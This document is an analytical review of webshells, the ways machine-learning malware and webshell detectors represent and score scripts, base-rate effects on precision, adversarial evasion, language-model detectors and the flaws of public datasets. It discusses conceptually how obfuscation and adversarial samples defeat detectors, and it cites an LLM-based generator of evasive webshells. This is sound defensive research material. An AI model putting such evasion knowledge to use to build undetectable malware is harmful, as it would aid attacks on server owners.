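# Generating adversarial samples to evaluate machine-learning malware and webshell detectors

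## Webshells, malware and the detectors that learn to find them

Malware is software written to damage a computer, steal from it or control it without its owner's consent. A malware detector labels files as malicious or benign. Older detectors compare each file with a list of known patterns. Many newer ones are classifiers, statistical models trained on large collections of labeled files. Malware authors can change their files to get past either kind, so researchers test detectors with malicious files altered to look benign. They have done this with Windows programs and with webshells, malicious scripts on a web server that let an attacker control it remotely.

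### What a webshell is and why attackers leave one behind

When a visitor's browser requests a page, the web server runs the script at that address, often written in PHP, and sends back the script's output. A webshell is a script that lets an attacker run commands on the server in the same way. The attacker gets the script into a folder from which the server runs files, then requests its address with a command included. The script carries out the command and returns the output as a web page. According to *Can LLMs Handle WebShell Detection?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can then steal data and compromise the wider system.

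Compiled malware is source code that a compiler has turned into machine instructions. On Windows, the resulting file follows a fixed layout called the Portable Executable format. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, summarises that layout: headers hold the information the operating system needs to load the program, a table gives the location of each section, and the sections hold the code, resources and stored values. A webshell is text that an interpreter on the server runs on request, and it only has to follow the grammar of its language. It can be a few lines long or sit inside a large file of harmless code. In the 26,594 PHP scripts that Han and colleagues assembled, webshells averaged about 30,900 tokens (the word fragments in which language models measure text) and benign scripts about 2,200. The longest webshell ran to almost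 1.4 million. Some of that length may be artificial, since the researchers added synthetic obfuscation to the webshells they had collected, which means rewriting code to make its purpose hard to read without changing its behaviour.

Attackers value webshells because they can keep working after the server's owner patches the flaw that let the attacker in, since the patch does not delete the attacker's file. The attacker also does not need a stolen password or a program that connects outward, because each command arrives as a web request among thousands of others. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm, describes a typical case. During 2025, several groups exploited a flaw in an SAP server product that let anyone upload files without logging in. In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated, they did little beyond installing webshells or other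 backdoors and looking around. One espionage group in the Asia-Pacific region sent commands to webshells on servers with this flaw, but Mandiant could not establish whether that group had installed them.

### How common webshells are

*Talos IR trends Q4 2024*, a quarterly summary of cases handled by Cisco's incident responders, reports that attackers deployed webshells in 35% of incidents in the last three months of 2024, up from less than 10% in the previous quarter. The attackers used open-source and publicly available webshells. In 40% of the webshell cases, poor separation between parts of the network and access to administrative shares let them move to other machines.

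That quarter was probably unusual. Cisco's researchers told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that webshell use varies with the groups deploying them and with the discovery of new flaws to exploit. Mandiant's figure for all of 2025 is much lower, at 14.8%, though webshells still ranked seventh by frequency among specific attack techniques.

The closest thing to a regular measure of webshell use in 2026 is how often intruders got in by exploiting a public-facing application, a common step before installing a webshell. Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q1 2026* put this at 18% of cases with a known point of entry, down from a high of 62% the year before, when attackers were exploiting a group of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint servers. Phishing dominated the second quarter, when the most common way of keeping access was a mailbox rule that hides emails from the account's owner (Cisco Talos, *IR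 trends Q2 2026*). Exploitation was back up to one third of cases in the third quarter. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) also describes an espionage campaign against the telecommunications sector in which the intruders kept hidden access through a webshell implant that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, is known to use.

Defenders often have little time. In one case from Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q4 2025*, attackers exploited a server flaw very shortly after it became public, then deployed webshells that worked in several stages. Webshells are also easy to obtain. *Webshells Remain Popular*, a June note for the SANS Internet Storm Center (Mertens, 2026), examines a new PHP webshell that its author had put on a public code-sharing site two months earlier and advertised as undetectable. Mertens found its features conventional.

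These percentages cover only incidents serious enough for a company to call in responders. They do not measure the share of servers that carry a webshell, let alone the share of scripts on a server that are webshells, and this second share determines how useful a detector's alerts are.

### Signatures, static analysis and dynamic analysis

The oldest way to find a malicious file is by signature. An analyst finds a string of bytes or a pattern of code that identifies a known sample and adds it to a list. Matching is fast, and a well-chosen signature seldom flags a benign file. A match also tells the administrator exactly what the scanner found. But the method only works if someone has seen the pattern before. Han and colleagues call rule-based webshell detection brittle because obfuscation and a steady stream of new variants both break the match. Obfuscation is routine. Mandiant's ranking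 for 2025 has obfuscated files or information at 27.2%, and the webshell that Mertens examined came with an obfuscated version ready for download.

Matching a signature against a stored file is a simple form of static analysis, which means judging a file from its contents without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the file in an isolated environment and recording what it does, such as which files it opens, which other programs it starts and where it connects. Obfuscation is less effective against dynamic analysis, because the code must at some point carry out its purpose. However, dynamic analysis takes more time and equipment, and it reveals only behaviour that occurs during the run. Many webshells do nothing until a request arrives with the right parameter or password, so a test run without it may record only a script that prints an empty page.

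Static analysis is quicker and safer, and a scanner can apply it to every file on a disk. Ponte and colleagues compare 30 Windows detectors, all of them static.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

A trained detector labels a file by converting it into numbers, computing a score from those numbers, and comparing the score with a threshold.

The numbers are called features. For Windows programs, the widely used EMBER feature set covers general facts about the file, its headers and sections, the functions it imports from or exports to other software, and statistics on its bytes and text strings. Each file becomes a fixed-length list of numbers, or a point in what researchers call feature space. Other detectors pass the raw bytes to a neural network, which learns its own features during training instead of using a hand-made list.

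For scripts, a feature can be a simple count. Han and colleagues listed PHP functions that webshells tend to rely on, such as those that run system commands or decode hidden text, and counted the calls to them. Webshells averaged 22.76 calls per file, and benign scripts averaged 0.74. A detector could partly separate the two using that count alone, but benign scripts also run commands and decode text, so learned webshell detectors use richer representations of the code.

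Training sets the model's internal parameters so that malicious examples get high scores and benign ones low scores. The score of file *x*, written *s*(*x*), ranges from 0 to 1, and the detector flags the file if *s*(*x*) is at least the threshold *t*. Whoever runs the detector chooses *t*. Lowering it catches more malware but raises more false alarms. Detectors are hard to compare when some use stricter thresholds than others, so Ponte and colleagues set the threshold, where a model's design allows it, at the point where the model wrongly flags 1% of benign files.

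### Precision, recall and the base-rate problem

Every decision ends in one of four ways. A true positive (TP) is a malicious file that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a benign file that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it passes. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are right.
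- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious files that the detector catches.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign files that it wrongly flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single figure that is high only when precision and recall are both high.

A detector's precision and recall can differ widely. When Han and colleagues gave scripts to general-purpose language models with no special preparation, GPT-4 had high precision but a recall of 85.98%, so it missed about one webshell in seven. Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B, a much smaller model, had the opposite problem, with a precision of 38.93%, so roughly six in ten of its alerts were false. Both models are now old, but any detector has to trade missed webshells against false alerts.

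Recall and the false positive rate each concern one class of file, malicious or benign, so neither depends on how many webshells there are. Precision does. If a fraction *p* of files are webshells, and the detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Suppose a server holds 50,000 scripts, 5 of them webshells, and a detector has 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On average, the detector will catch 4.9 webshells and flag about 500 of the 49,995 benign scripts. An administrator who opens an alert at random therefore has roughly a 1% chance of finding a webshell.

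The same detector would look excellent in a typical experiment. In the collection Han and colleagues built, 4,929 of the 26,594 scripts are webshells, or nearly one in five. Recall and the false positive rate are the same for both settings in the table.

| | Collection of Han and colleagues | Example server |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 26,594 | 50,000 |
| Webshells | 4,929 | 5 |
| Webshells caught | about 4,830 | about 5 |
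| False alarms | about 217 | about 500 |
| Precision | 96% | 1% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The detector is the same in both columns, so an administrator cannot predict its performance on a real server from a published F1 of 0.97. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that labelled every script on the example server benign would be right 99.99% of the time. For half the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate at which Ponte and colleagues calibrate.

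The burden may be lighter in practice because most scripts on a server seldom change. An administrator can clear the 500 false alarms once and then check only new or modified files. This helps less on a busy hosting service, where customers upload new code every day.

### Adversarial samples

All these measures are reliable only if future malicious files resemble those in the test set, and attackers have good reason to make files that differ. An adversarial sample is a malicious file altered so that a detector labels it benign. To make one, a tester starts with a malicious file *x* that the detector flags and looks for a version *x*′ that does the same harm but scores below the threshold *t*.

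Malware researchers took the idea of adversarial samples from image recognition, where a slight change to the pixels can make a classifier mislabel a picture. A program, unlike a picture, may stop working when its bytes are changed, so the tester has to work on real files and keep them functioning. Adversarial samples overlap with ordinary obfuscation but have a narrower aim, which is to move one detector's score across one threshold. Obfuscation makes code hard to read, and it can make a trained detector more likely to flag a file. For example, Han and colleagues treat certain functions as signs of a webshell, including those that encode or encrypt text.

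How hard it is to evade a detector depends on what the tester knows. In a white-box test, the tester sees the detector's internals, including its trained parameters, and can calculate which changes would lower the score most. Ponte and colleagues describe this as the worst case for the defender. In a black-box test, the tester sees only outputs. These may be scores, which show whether each change helped, or just labels, which reveal much less. A tester with no access to the target can make samples against a substitute detector and hope they also evade the real one. If they do, the samples are said to transfer. Transfer also helps with diagnosis, because a sample that evades only one model may exploit a quirk of that model, while one that evades several suggests that they share a weakness.

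Defenders generate adversarial samples mainly to measure how far a detector's recall falls when attackers try to evade it. An ordinary test set cannot show this, because most of its files were not made to evade that detector. Ponte and colleagues therefore measure how many altered programs each model still catches as the permitted amount of change grows. This distinguishes a model that fails after a few altered bytes from one that fails only after heavy rewriting. Defenders can also add the generated samples, correctly labeled, to the training data.

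The threshold matters in these tests as much as in ordinary ones. A defender can always catch more altered files by lowering it, but the detector will then produce more false alarms. On the example server, a false positive rate of 3% instead of 1% would add about 1,000 false alarms to every full scan. The evasion rate, the share of generated samples that a detector fails to flag, is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the detector's false positive rate at the threshold used.

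## How learned webshell detectors read a script

The changes a tester must make to push a file's score below the threshold depend on what the detector measures. A detector can represent a PHP script as text, as a tree of its grammatical parts, as the low-level instructions PHP compiles it to, as a graph of the order in which those instructions can run, or as a few summary statistics. Obfuscation affects each representation differently.

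### Text, trees, opcodes and graphs

Source text needs the least preparation. The detector splits the script into tokens, and a neural network turns the sequence into a vector. Many webshell detectors use CodeBERT, a network pretrained on a large body of code. Text preserves names and string contents, which can be informative but are also the easiest parts to obfuscate, since renaming a variable doesn't change what a script does. *ShellForge* (Ding, 2026) evaluated several representations separately on 10,937 PHP files, and text alone reached an F1 of 0.971. The drawbacks are the computing time and a limit on how many tokens the network accepts.

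A syntax tree records how the tokens fit together. An assignment, for example, becomes a node with a variable on one branch and perhaps a function call on the other. Detectors often keep only the types of the nodes, so renaming identifiers doesn't change the representation. But many harmless scripts then have the same shapes as webshells. In Ding's test, the tree alone had a recall of 0.958 but a precision of only 0.796. Code inside an encoded string appears in the tree only as a string node, whatever the string decodes to. A parser may also fail on a file deliberately made hard to parse.

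A partial remedy is to decode while parsing. In *Distilling Benign Knowledge with Fine-Grained AST Fragments*, Gao, Chen and colleagues modified PHP's engine to evaluate constant expressions and run common decoding functions as it built the tree. Processing took no more than a second for 99.8% of 100 million scripts, and 34 seconds for the slowest. Decoding can help only when the encoded text is in the file, and a webshell may instead receive it with a web request.

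Gao and colleagues collected fragments of trees from benign software and cleared a new script only if the collection already contained every fragment of its tree. At a cloud company that receives about 100 million new PHP scripts a day, this method cleared 97.63% of them and removed about 700 false alarms daily. Two experts found no mistakes in ten weeks of checking. However, they examined only scripts on which the method and the company's scanner disagreed, so a webshell that got past both would have gone unnoticed.

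Before running a script, PHP compiles it to opcodes, which are low-level instructions such as "assign a value" or "call a function". *Long PHP webshell files detection based on sliding window attention* (Wang, Wang and Hao, 2025) argues that opcodes give the defender a natural advantage, because compiling strips out comments and layout, and attackers mostly disguise the source code. *Research and application of artificial intelligence based webshell detection model* (2024), a literature review, favors source text and cites the objection that two scripts with completely different logic can look identical as opcodes.

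Operands, the values on which each instruction acts, may explain much of this disagreement. The instruction to call a function is the same whether the function prints a date or runs a system command, and only the operand differs. Wang and colleagues got 94.6% accuracy from instructions alone and 99.2% when they added decoded operands. Like trees, opcodes do not show code inside an encoded string, because PHP does not compile that code until the script decodes and runs it. Extracting opcodes also requires a PHP engine and a file that compiles.

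A control-flow graph adds the possible order of execution. Its nodes are statements or blocks of instructions, and its edges show what can run next, including across function calls. A graph neural network updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, so information can travel along a path from the line that reads a request to the line that runs a command, even if they are in different functions. Graphs need the most preparation, and irrelevant branches clutter them. If a script computes a function's name at run time, static analysis may also be unable to determine where the call's edge should lead.

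On the same data, Ding measured an F1 of 0.983 for a tree-based detector, 0.982 for one using opcodes and statistics, and 0.986 for one using control-flow graphs. The test set held about 1,094 files, so the three made between 14 and 18 errors each, and a difference of four errors is too small to show which is best.

### Entropy and other statistics

The cheapest representation is a short list of numbers about the whole file, such as its average line length and how often it calls risky functions. Many detectors include Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a file uses its characters. If character *u* makes up a fraction *p*(*u*) of the file, then

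*H* = −Σ *p*(*u*) log₂ *p*(*u*),

where the sum runs over every character that occurs. A file consisting of one repeated character has an entropy of 0 bits. Base64, a common encoding, writes data using 64 printable characters, and if they are all equally frequent the entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Ordinary code uses some characters far more than others and scores lower, so a large encoded block raises a file's entropy.

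Shuffling every character in a file leaves its entropy unchanged, because entropy doesn't depend on order. Entropy also doesn't measure what the code does. A short webshell in plain code may have an unremarkable value, and a few malicious lines in a large file barely change it. In Ding's comparison, a detector using only statistics had a precision of 0.943 but found only half of the webshells. Adding the statistics to source text still raised F1 from 0.971 to 0.982.

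Entropy can be worthless as a detection signal when used alone with a badly chosen threshold. Gao and colleagues ran an entropy-based scanner on 132,333 benign and 50,063 malicious files. It flagged 96.7% of the malicious files but also 97.1% of the benign ones. Only 27.4% of the flagged files were malicious, the same share as in the whole collection, so the scanner did no better than picking files at random. Gao and colleagues suspect that the default threshold was too low.

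### Long files

The longest webshell in Han and colleagues' collection has 1,386,438 tokens, too many even for a language model that accepts a million tokens at once. CodeBERT-based detectors often accept only a few hundred. The simplest solution is to truncate the file, but this may remove the malicious part.

Ding compared several ways of shortening files. Keeping only the beginning gave an F1 of 0.969, and splitting the same total length between the beginning and the end gave 0.970, a difference of about one file. Replacing very long strings with a placeholder helped much more, raising F1 to 0.988 when only the beginning was kept and to 0.993 when both ends were. The placeholder marks where a long string was, but the string's contents are lost, and they may include the webshell's actual instructions.

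A sliding window covers the whole file instead. CodeBERT's self-attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Wang and colleagues divide the opcode sequence into overlapping windows of *W* tokens, each starting *S* tokens after the previous one, where *S* is smaller than *W*. A sequence of *n* tokens then takes roughly *nW*²/*S* comparisons instead of *n*². For 100,000 tokens, with windows of 512 and steps of 256, that is about 100 million comparisons instead of 10 billion.

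The detector must then combine the results from the windows into one verdict. Wang and colleagues average the windows' vectors, which risks diluting a small malicious part. The example above has about 390 windows, so each contributes under 0.3% of the average. Gao and colleagues give a real case of dilution, although with a different classifier. Someone had inserted one malicious line into a long file of interface text. The classifier passed the whole file with a benign score of 54.2, but flagged the malicious fragment on its own with a benign score of 0.7.

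Neupane, Ku and Lim, in *A Modular and Model-Agnostic LLM Framework for PHP Webshell Detection*, take the opposite approach and flag a file if a language model flags any of its overlapping chunks. This avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely as the number of chunks grows. If the model wrongly flags a benign chunk with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a benign file of *k* chunks with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. At *f* = 1% and *k* = 50, that probability is 39%. Neupane and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble when malicious logic is spread over several chunks.

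### Behaviour-based extraction and the BFAD study

Han and colleagues shorten files by extracting the code around calls to sensitive PHP functions. Their method, Behavioral Function-Aware Detection (BFAD), sorts these functions into six groups, including running system commands, network communication and encryption. It merges extracts that overlap and, if the language model's input limit allows, adds pieces from the rest of the file, because a sensitive call can look more suspicious out of context. At least one listed function appeared in 91.16% of webshells and 20.49% of benign files, so about 9% of webshells have no calls for BFAD to extract code around.

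BFAD also gives the model one solved example, a script with its correct label. To choose it, the researchers give each function type *f* a weight *w*<sub>*f*</sub> that reflects how much more webshells use it than benign files do. The similarity between scripts *x* and *y* is then

Sim(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*<sub>*f*</sub> *s*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*, *y*),

where *s*<sub>*f*</sub> compares the code that the two scripts have around functions of type *f*. A random 60% of the 26,594 scripts served as the library of examples.

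The researchers tested seven language models with and without BFAD, and did not train them further. For comparison, they trained four conventional detectors. The two that read source text reached F1 scores of 93.80% and 94.80%, and a simple graph network reached 94.90%. The best was a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbouring node. Its published F1 is 98.87%, though the published precision and recall imply 98.4%.

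| Language model | F1 unaided | F1 with BFAD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.46% | 99.35% | 6.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.77% | 98.40% | 3.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 96.39% | 96.75% | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B | 55.93% | 63.64% | 7.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.37% | 93.69% | 9.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.84% | 65.33% | 14.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 31.44% | 82.67% | 51.23 |

No unaided language model matched the graph attention network. The large models rarely raised false alarms, and GPT-4 raised none, but they missed webshells surrounded by plausible-looking code. The small models tended to flag risky function names regardless of context, and the smallest flagged nearly everything.

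Han and colleagues report an average F1 gain of 13.82% from BFAD, while the gains in their table average 13.4 points. More than half of the total gain comes from the smallest model, which the researchers suspect was largely copying the example's label. Without that model, the average is 7.1 points. Only GPT-4 beat the graph attention network's published score in their figures, although they write that three large models outperformed the earlier detectors.

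For GPT-4, most of the improvement came from extraction, which raised F1 from 92.46% to 98.38% before the researchers added any example. Adding a random example cut F1 to 76.22%, mainly by causing false alarms. An example chosen by whole-file similarity gave 96.32%, and one chosen by BFAD's weighted method gave 99.35%.

These results may not fully carry over to a real server. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 800 scripts, including about 155 webshells. At that size, GPT-4's rise in recall from 85.98% to 98.71% means it detected about 20 more webshells. It raised no false alarms on the roughly 650 benign scripts, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.46%, or about 230 false alarms on a server with 50,000 scripts. According to Gao and colleagues, industry does not accept a false positive rate above one in 10,000. The webshells also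 came from public repositories, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

### Tests of newer models

The BFAD models are several generations old, and no webshell test of the strongest models of late 2026 appears to be public. Neupane and colleagues' 2026 study also used older models. It tested them on 657 webshells and 657 benign files, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did best among the models that can run on a defender's own hardware, with an F1 of 98.25%. Further training on webshells raised its recall from 98.02% to 99.39%, which means it caught nine more webshells. But its precision fell from 98.47% to 83.61%, which means about 128 false alarms instead of 10.

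Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) compared 13 newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemma 4, on a related task in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*. F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. The test used only 10 malicious and 93 benign files, so each malicious file a model missed lowered its recall by ten percentage points. On a separate task of identifying which behaviours made a package malicious, the models did worse on longer code.

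*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) covers web attack payloads, the malicious text in web requests. Four recent models caught between 94.9% and 98.3% of 117 attacks. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, caught 112 but also flagged 23 of 75 benign requests. A rule-based web firewall caught 113 and flagged 15 benign requests, so it did at least as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro on this test.

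Finding accidental security flaws is less similar to webshell detection, since the programmer had no malicious purpose to recognise. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate on WordPress plugins, at 63%. Models have improved quickly since, and the best current ones would probably do better on all three tasks. These studies cannot show whether newer models also raise fewer false alarms on benign PHP, which matters more to a server administrator.

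Language models may be too expensive for routine scanning. Neupane and colleagues suggest using rules that need little compute to choose which files the model reads. They also prefer models that run locally, because many organisations cannot send their source code to another company.

### Why detectors mistake obfuscation for malice

Training favors any feature that separates the two classes, even one unrelated to harm. In the collection of Han and colleagues, 69.39% of webshells call a function that encodes or encrypts data, against 9.86% of benign files. Finding such a call therefore multiplies the odds that a script is a webshell by about seven. This raises the probability from 18.5% to about 62% in their collection, but only from 0.01% to 0.07% on the earlier example server, which has 5 webshells among 50,000 scripts. A detector trained on the collection would count the call as strong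 evidence of a webshell even on the server, where almost every script that makes such a call is benign.

Companies that sell PHP software often obfuscate it to enforce licences or prevent tampering. If the benign samples in a training set come mainly from open-source projects, whose developers want others to read the code, the detector trains on few examples of harmless obfuscation.

Ren, Qiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation*, using JavaScript, the language of browser scripts. They trained four detectors on sets in which every malicious script was obfuscated and no benign script was. The detectors then caught all obfuscated malicious scripts but passed only 14% to 20% of obfuscated benign ones. When the researchers instead obfuscated only the benign training scripts, the detectors passed at least 94% of obfuscated benign scripts but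 caught only 14% to 54% of obfuscated malicious ones. The harmful behaviour was the same throughout, so the detectors must have been relying largely on the obfuscation.

Less extreme training sets also caused problems. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on CodeBERT's vectors for unaltered scripts, then obfuscated the test scripts. The average false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 77.5%. Using the same kind of obfuscation in training and testing largely solved the problem for the four detectors, but it returned when the training and test scripts were obfuscated differently. The researchers conclude that the features capture only shallow differences in code. PHP detectors can fail in the same way. Ding's detector wrongly flagged 86% of a set of harmless obfuscated scripts until similar scripts were added to its training data.

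Obfuscation still has some value as evidence. In *Know Your Malware Part Two*, Wordfence, which sells WordPress security software, describes certain combinations of obfuscation techniques as a strong signal of malicious activity and reports very few false positives from rules that look for them. Some combinations may plausibly be rare in licensed software, though Wordfence gives no rate.

The confusion also makes detectors miss webshells. In the first experiment by Ren and colleagues, the detector that used the most information about program structure recognised only 14% of unobfuscated malicious scripts. An attacker would evade such a detector more easily with readable code, which language models write by default.

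### Rules for AI-written webshells

MacDonald, who develops an open-source malware scanner and so has a stake in the answer, argues in *AI-Generated Webshells* that rules can detect webshells written by language models. A language model can word each webshell differently, which defeats signatures based on exact bytes. These webshells typically have long descriptive names, helpful comments and many small functions. But a webshell still has to receive instructions from a request, usually decode them, and pass them to something that executes them, and PHP has a limited number of functions for each step. A rule that looks for all these elements anywhere in a file can ignore the wording around them.

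The argument is sensible, but its only evidence is two short example scripts, one in the style of a human attacker and one in the style of a language model. MacDonald gives no detection or false positive rate. MacDonald concedes that the general rule would match legitimate plugins, so the scanner needs further conditions, and also acknowledges that some webshells escape a rule applied to one file at a time.

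Measurements of existing rule-based tools are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues found recalls of 53.1% and 66.8% for two scanners, both with a precision of 96.4%. Neupane and colleagues tested a set of text patterns that caught 46.58% of webshells. One tool that Gao and colleagues ran caught about 94% of webshells but flagged 9.46% of benign files, while another caught 35% and flagged only 0.21%. None of these tests separately measured rules like MacDonald's or the detection of webshells known to be AI-written.

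Ding's experiment comes closer, because a language model trained for the purpose wrote the webshells. The test mixed 1,138 of them with 1,090 harmless scripts that kept the same obfuscation. A scanner combining rules with static code inspection reached 84.6% accuracy, while four learned detectors that had never trained on such files reached between 52% and 59%. The learned detectors caught at least as many webshells as the scanner, with recalls from 0.695 to 0.936 against its 0.695, but they were less accurate overall because they also flagged most of the harmless scripts.

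The comparison also favoured the scanner, because Ding had selected the webshells for their ability to evade a learned detector. Commercial products did much worse against the same generator. 93.9% of its output evaded the engines on VirusTotal, an online service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. These webshells were heavily obfuscated, unlike the tidy code that MacDonald describes, so the claim about plain AI-written webshells remains untested. Testing it would require a large independent sample of such webshells and many legitimate plugins that accept input and run commands.

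## Public datasets for webshell detection and what they lack

No public webshell collection could support such a test. The largest in common use contains about 5,000 webshells, all in PHP, and most collections take their samples from the same public code-sharing sites.

### The main collections

The oldest collection still in use, tennc, began in 2013. In *Enhancing Webshell Detection With Deep Learning-Powered Methods*, a doctoral thesis that compares five collections, Le (2024) reports that volunteers had expanded tennc to about 2,000 scripts in several languages by 2022. Le describes it as noisy, with many duplicates and some benign files among the webshells. PHP-Webshell-Dataset, last updated in 2020, contains 2,917 webshells from earlier collections, including tennc. Le counts 12 sources, while Ding (2025), in *A Reward-driven Automated Webshell Malicious-code Generator for Red-teaming*,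 counts 17.

Academic groups have built smaller sets with more care. *WebSHArk 1.0* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2015) presented 809 webshells in PHP, ASP.NET, Java's JSP and other languages. *No Honor Among Thieves* (Starov, Dahse and colleagues, 2016) studied 1,449 files from underground hacking sites and honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. Both groups share their data only on request.

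In *CWSOGG*, Pang, Liang and colleagues (2023) built a clean set of 4,375 webshells because they could not find enough data, then used a search algorithm to generate obfuscated webshells. Later papers use the name CWSOGG for the generated samples, so 4,375 should not be read as the number of those samples. Ding's 2025 paper wrongly credits the 4,375 webshells to Starov's group.

MWF, from Alibaba Cloud, is the main public set with family labels, which group webshells that share code or behaviour. It sorts 1,359 PHP webshells into 78 families, with 22 left over, and records which functions each one called when it ran in isolation. *Multi-language Webshell dataset* (Hannousse, 2021) offers malicious and benign scripts under a Creative Commons licence that permits reuse with credit. Wang and colleagues released a set, which Ding calls FWOID, of 5,001 webshells and 5,936 benign PHP files.

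| Collection | Latest version | Webshells | Languages | Also includes | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSHArk 1.0 | 2015 | 809 | several | – | on request |
| Starov and colleagues | 2016 | 1,449 before cleaning | mostly PHP | – | on request |
| PHP-Webshell-Dataset | 2020 | 2,917 | PHP | – | open |
| Hannousse | 2021 | not stated | several | benign scripts | open |
| tennc | 2022 | about 2,000 | several | – | open |
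| MWF | 2023 | 1,359 | PHP | families, function calls | open |
| FWOID | 2025 | 5,001 | PHP | 5,936 benign scripts | open |

No comparable new collection of real webshells appears to have come out in 2026, and the nearest additions are partly or wholly artificial. *Beyond Detection* (Han, 2025) describes four datasets, the largest with 1,617 samples in 81 families. They combine function-call records of real webshells that a cloud provider's scanner had flagged with records generated by a language model. In January 2026, Ding tested detectors on 2,228 scripts, all generated by language models.

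Distinct webshell files with reliable labels are scarce, though raw files are not. *Webshells Threat Hunting*, a March 2026 report by the security company Flare, describes hundreds of webshell collections on GitHub, which both defenders and attackers use.

### How researchers remove duplicates

Ma, Han and Zhou (2024), in *Large Language Models are Few-shot Generators*, gathered 28,770 samples from sites such as GitHub and Kaggle and kept 6,639. They discarded about 77% in three steps:

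1. They computed each file's MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of its exact contents. Identical files have identical hashes even if their names differ. Adding one space to a copy changes its hash, so this step finds only exact copies.
2. They compared syntax trees. Comments and layout leave no trace in a tree, so copies that differ only in these now match.
3. They compared opcode sequences and removed scripts that run the same instructions in the same order.

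A looser comparison finds more duplicates but may also delete files that differ in important ways. Unrelated scripts can share an opcode sequence, so a filter that ignores operands could discard a distinct webshell or treat a webshell and a harmless script as copies.

Obfuscation can cause errors in judging whether two files contain the same webshell. Files that hide different webshells in encoded strings inside the same wrapper may have matching opcodes, while one webshell hidden in two different wrappers looks like two webshells.

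Starov and colleagues tried to solve this by decoding the files. They began with 1,396 likely PHP webshells, stripped out comments and spacing, and replaced every variable and function name with a single name, which left 804 distinct scripts. They then sent these to a deobfuscation service, which failed on 143. Comparing the other 661 again left 607, so decoding exposed only 54 more duplicates, far fewer than the 143 scripts lost because the service could not process them. A dataset builder who discards such failures probably loses some of the hardest samples.

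Many webshell datasets are not thoroughly checked for duplicates. Hannousse compared hashes for scripts in every language but compared opcodes only for PHP, so slightly altered copies may remain among the scripts in other languages.

### Near-copies in training and test data

Duplicates do the most damage when a researcher splits a collection at random. Suppose the collection holds *k* near-identical copies of a webshell, and each file has an 80% chance of going into the training set. A copy that lands in the test set then has at least one twin in the training set with probability

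1 − 0.2<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

If a random split puts 80% of the files in the training set, a test file has an 80% chance of having a copy there when two copies exist, and a 99.2% chance when four exist. Ma and colleagues started with 4.3 raw files for every file they kept. The copies were surely not spread evenly, but a random split of the raw files would still have left many test webshells with a copy in the training data.

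A detector can recognise such twins without having learned anything general about webshells. If a share *d* of the test webshells have a twin in training, and the detector has recall *r*<sub>seen</sub> on these and *r*<sub>new</sub> on the rest, then

measured recall = *d* *r*<sub>seen</sub> + (1 − *d*) *r*<sub>new</sub>.

If 90% of the test webshells have copies in the training set, and a detector catches 99% of those but only 70% of the new ones, its measured recall is 96%. Similarly, if copies of a popular benign plugin are in both sets, the measured false positive rate is lower than it would be on unfamiliar software.

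Wang et al. and Ding both used 80% of FWOID for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Ding stratified the split so that each part had the same ratio of webshells to benign files, but stratification does not prevent near-copies of a training file from ending up in the test set. Such leakage may explain part of the accuracy that the learned detectors in Ding's comparison lost on machine-made scripts. Those webshells were also harder to detect because Ding had selected them for evasion, and nobody has separated the two effects.

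Generated files can also cause leakage between training and test data. After Ding added 1,090 harmless obfuscated scripts to the training data, the detector's false positive rate on a "held-out" set of such scripts fell to 2.02%. That set also has exactly 1,090 files. If the two sets overlap, the 2.02% partly reflects memorization of the training data.

### Why good data are scarce

Researchers concentrate on PHP because most websites use it (75.1%, according to a figure cited by Wang and colleagues). But the SharePoint and SAP servers that attackers exploited in 2025 run mainly on ASP.NET and Java, so a detector trained on PHP opcodes is no use there. Le found very few studies with methods that could detect webshells in other languages, and judged those methods too inaccurate for practical use.

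Labels are uncertain, partly because collectors make mistakes. Le found benign files in the most popular GitHub collections and needed security experts to remove them. More fundamentally, the same code can be legitimate or malicious depending on who installed it. An administrator may use a password-protected file manager that would be a webshell if an intruder had installed it. Starov and colleagues excluded tools made for legitimate administration and scripts that did nothing obviously malicious, such as those that only display a server's PHP settings, but another team could reasonably have kept some of them.

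Ownership of the samples is also unclear. Ding (2025) describes collections gathered from GitHub, forums and compromised servers as noisy and ambiguously licensed. Hannousse's dataset has a clear licence, but it is doubtful whether that licence can cover scripts whose authors never agreed to it.

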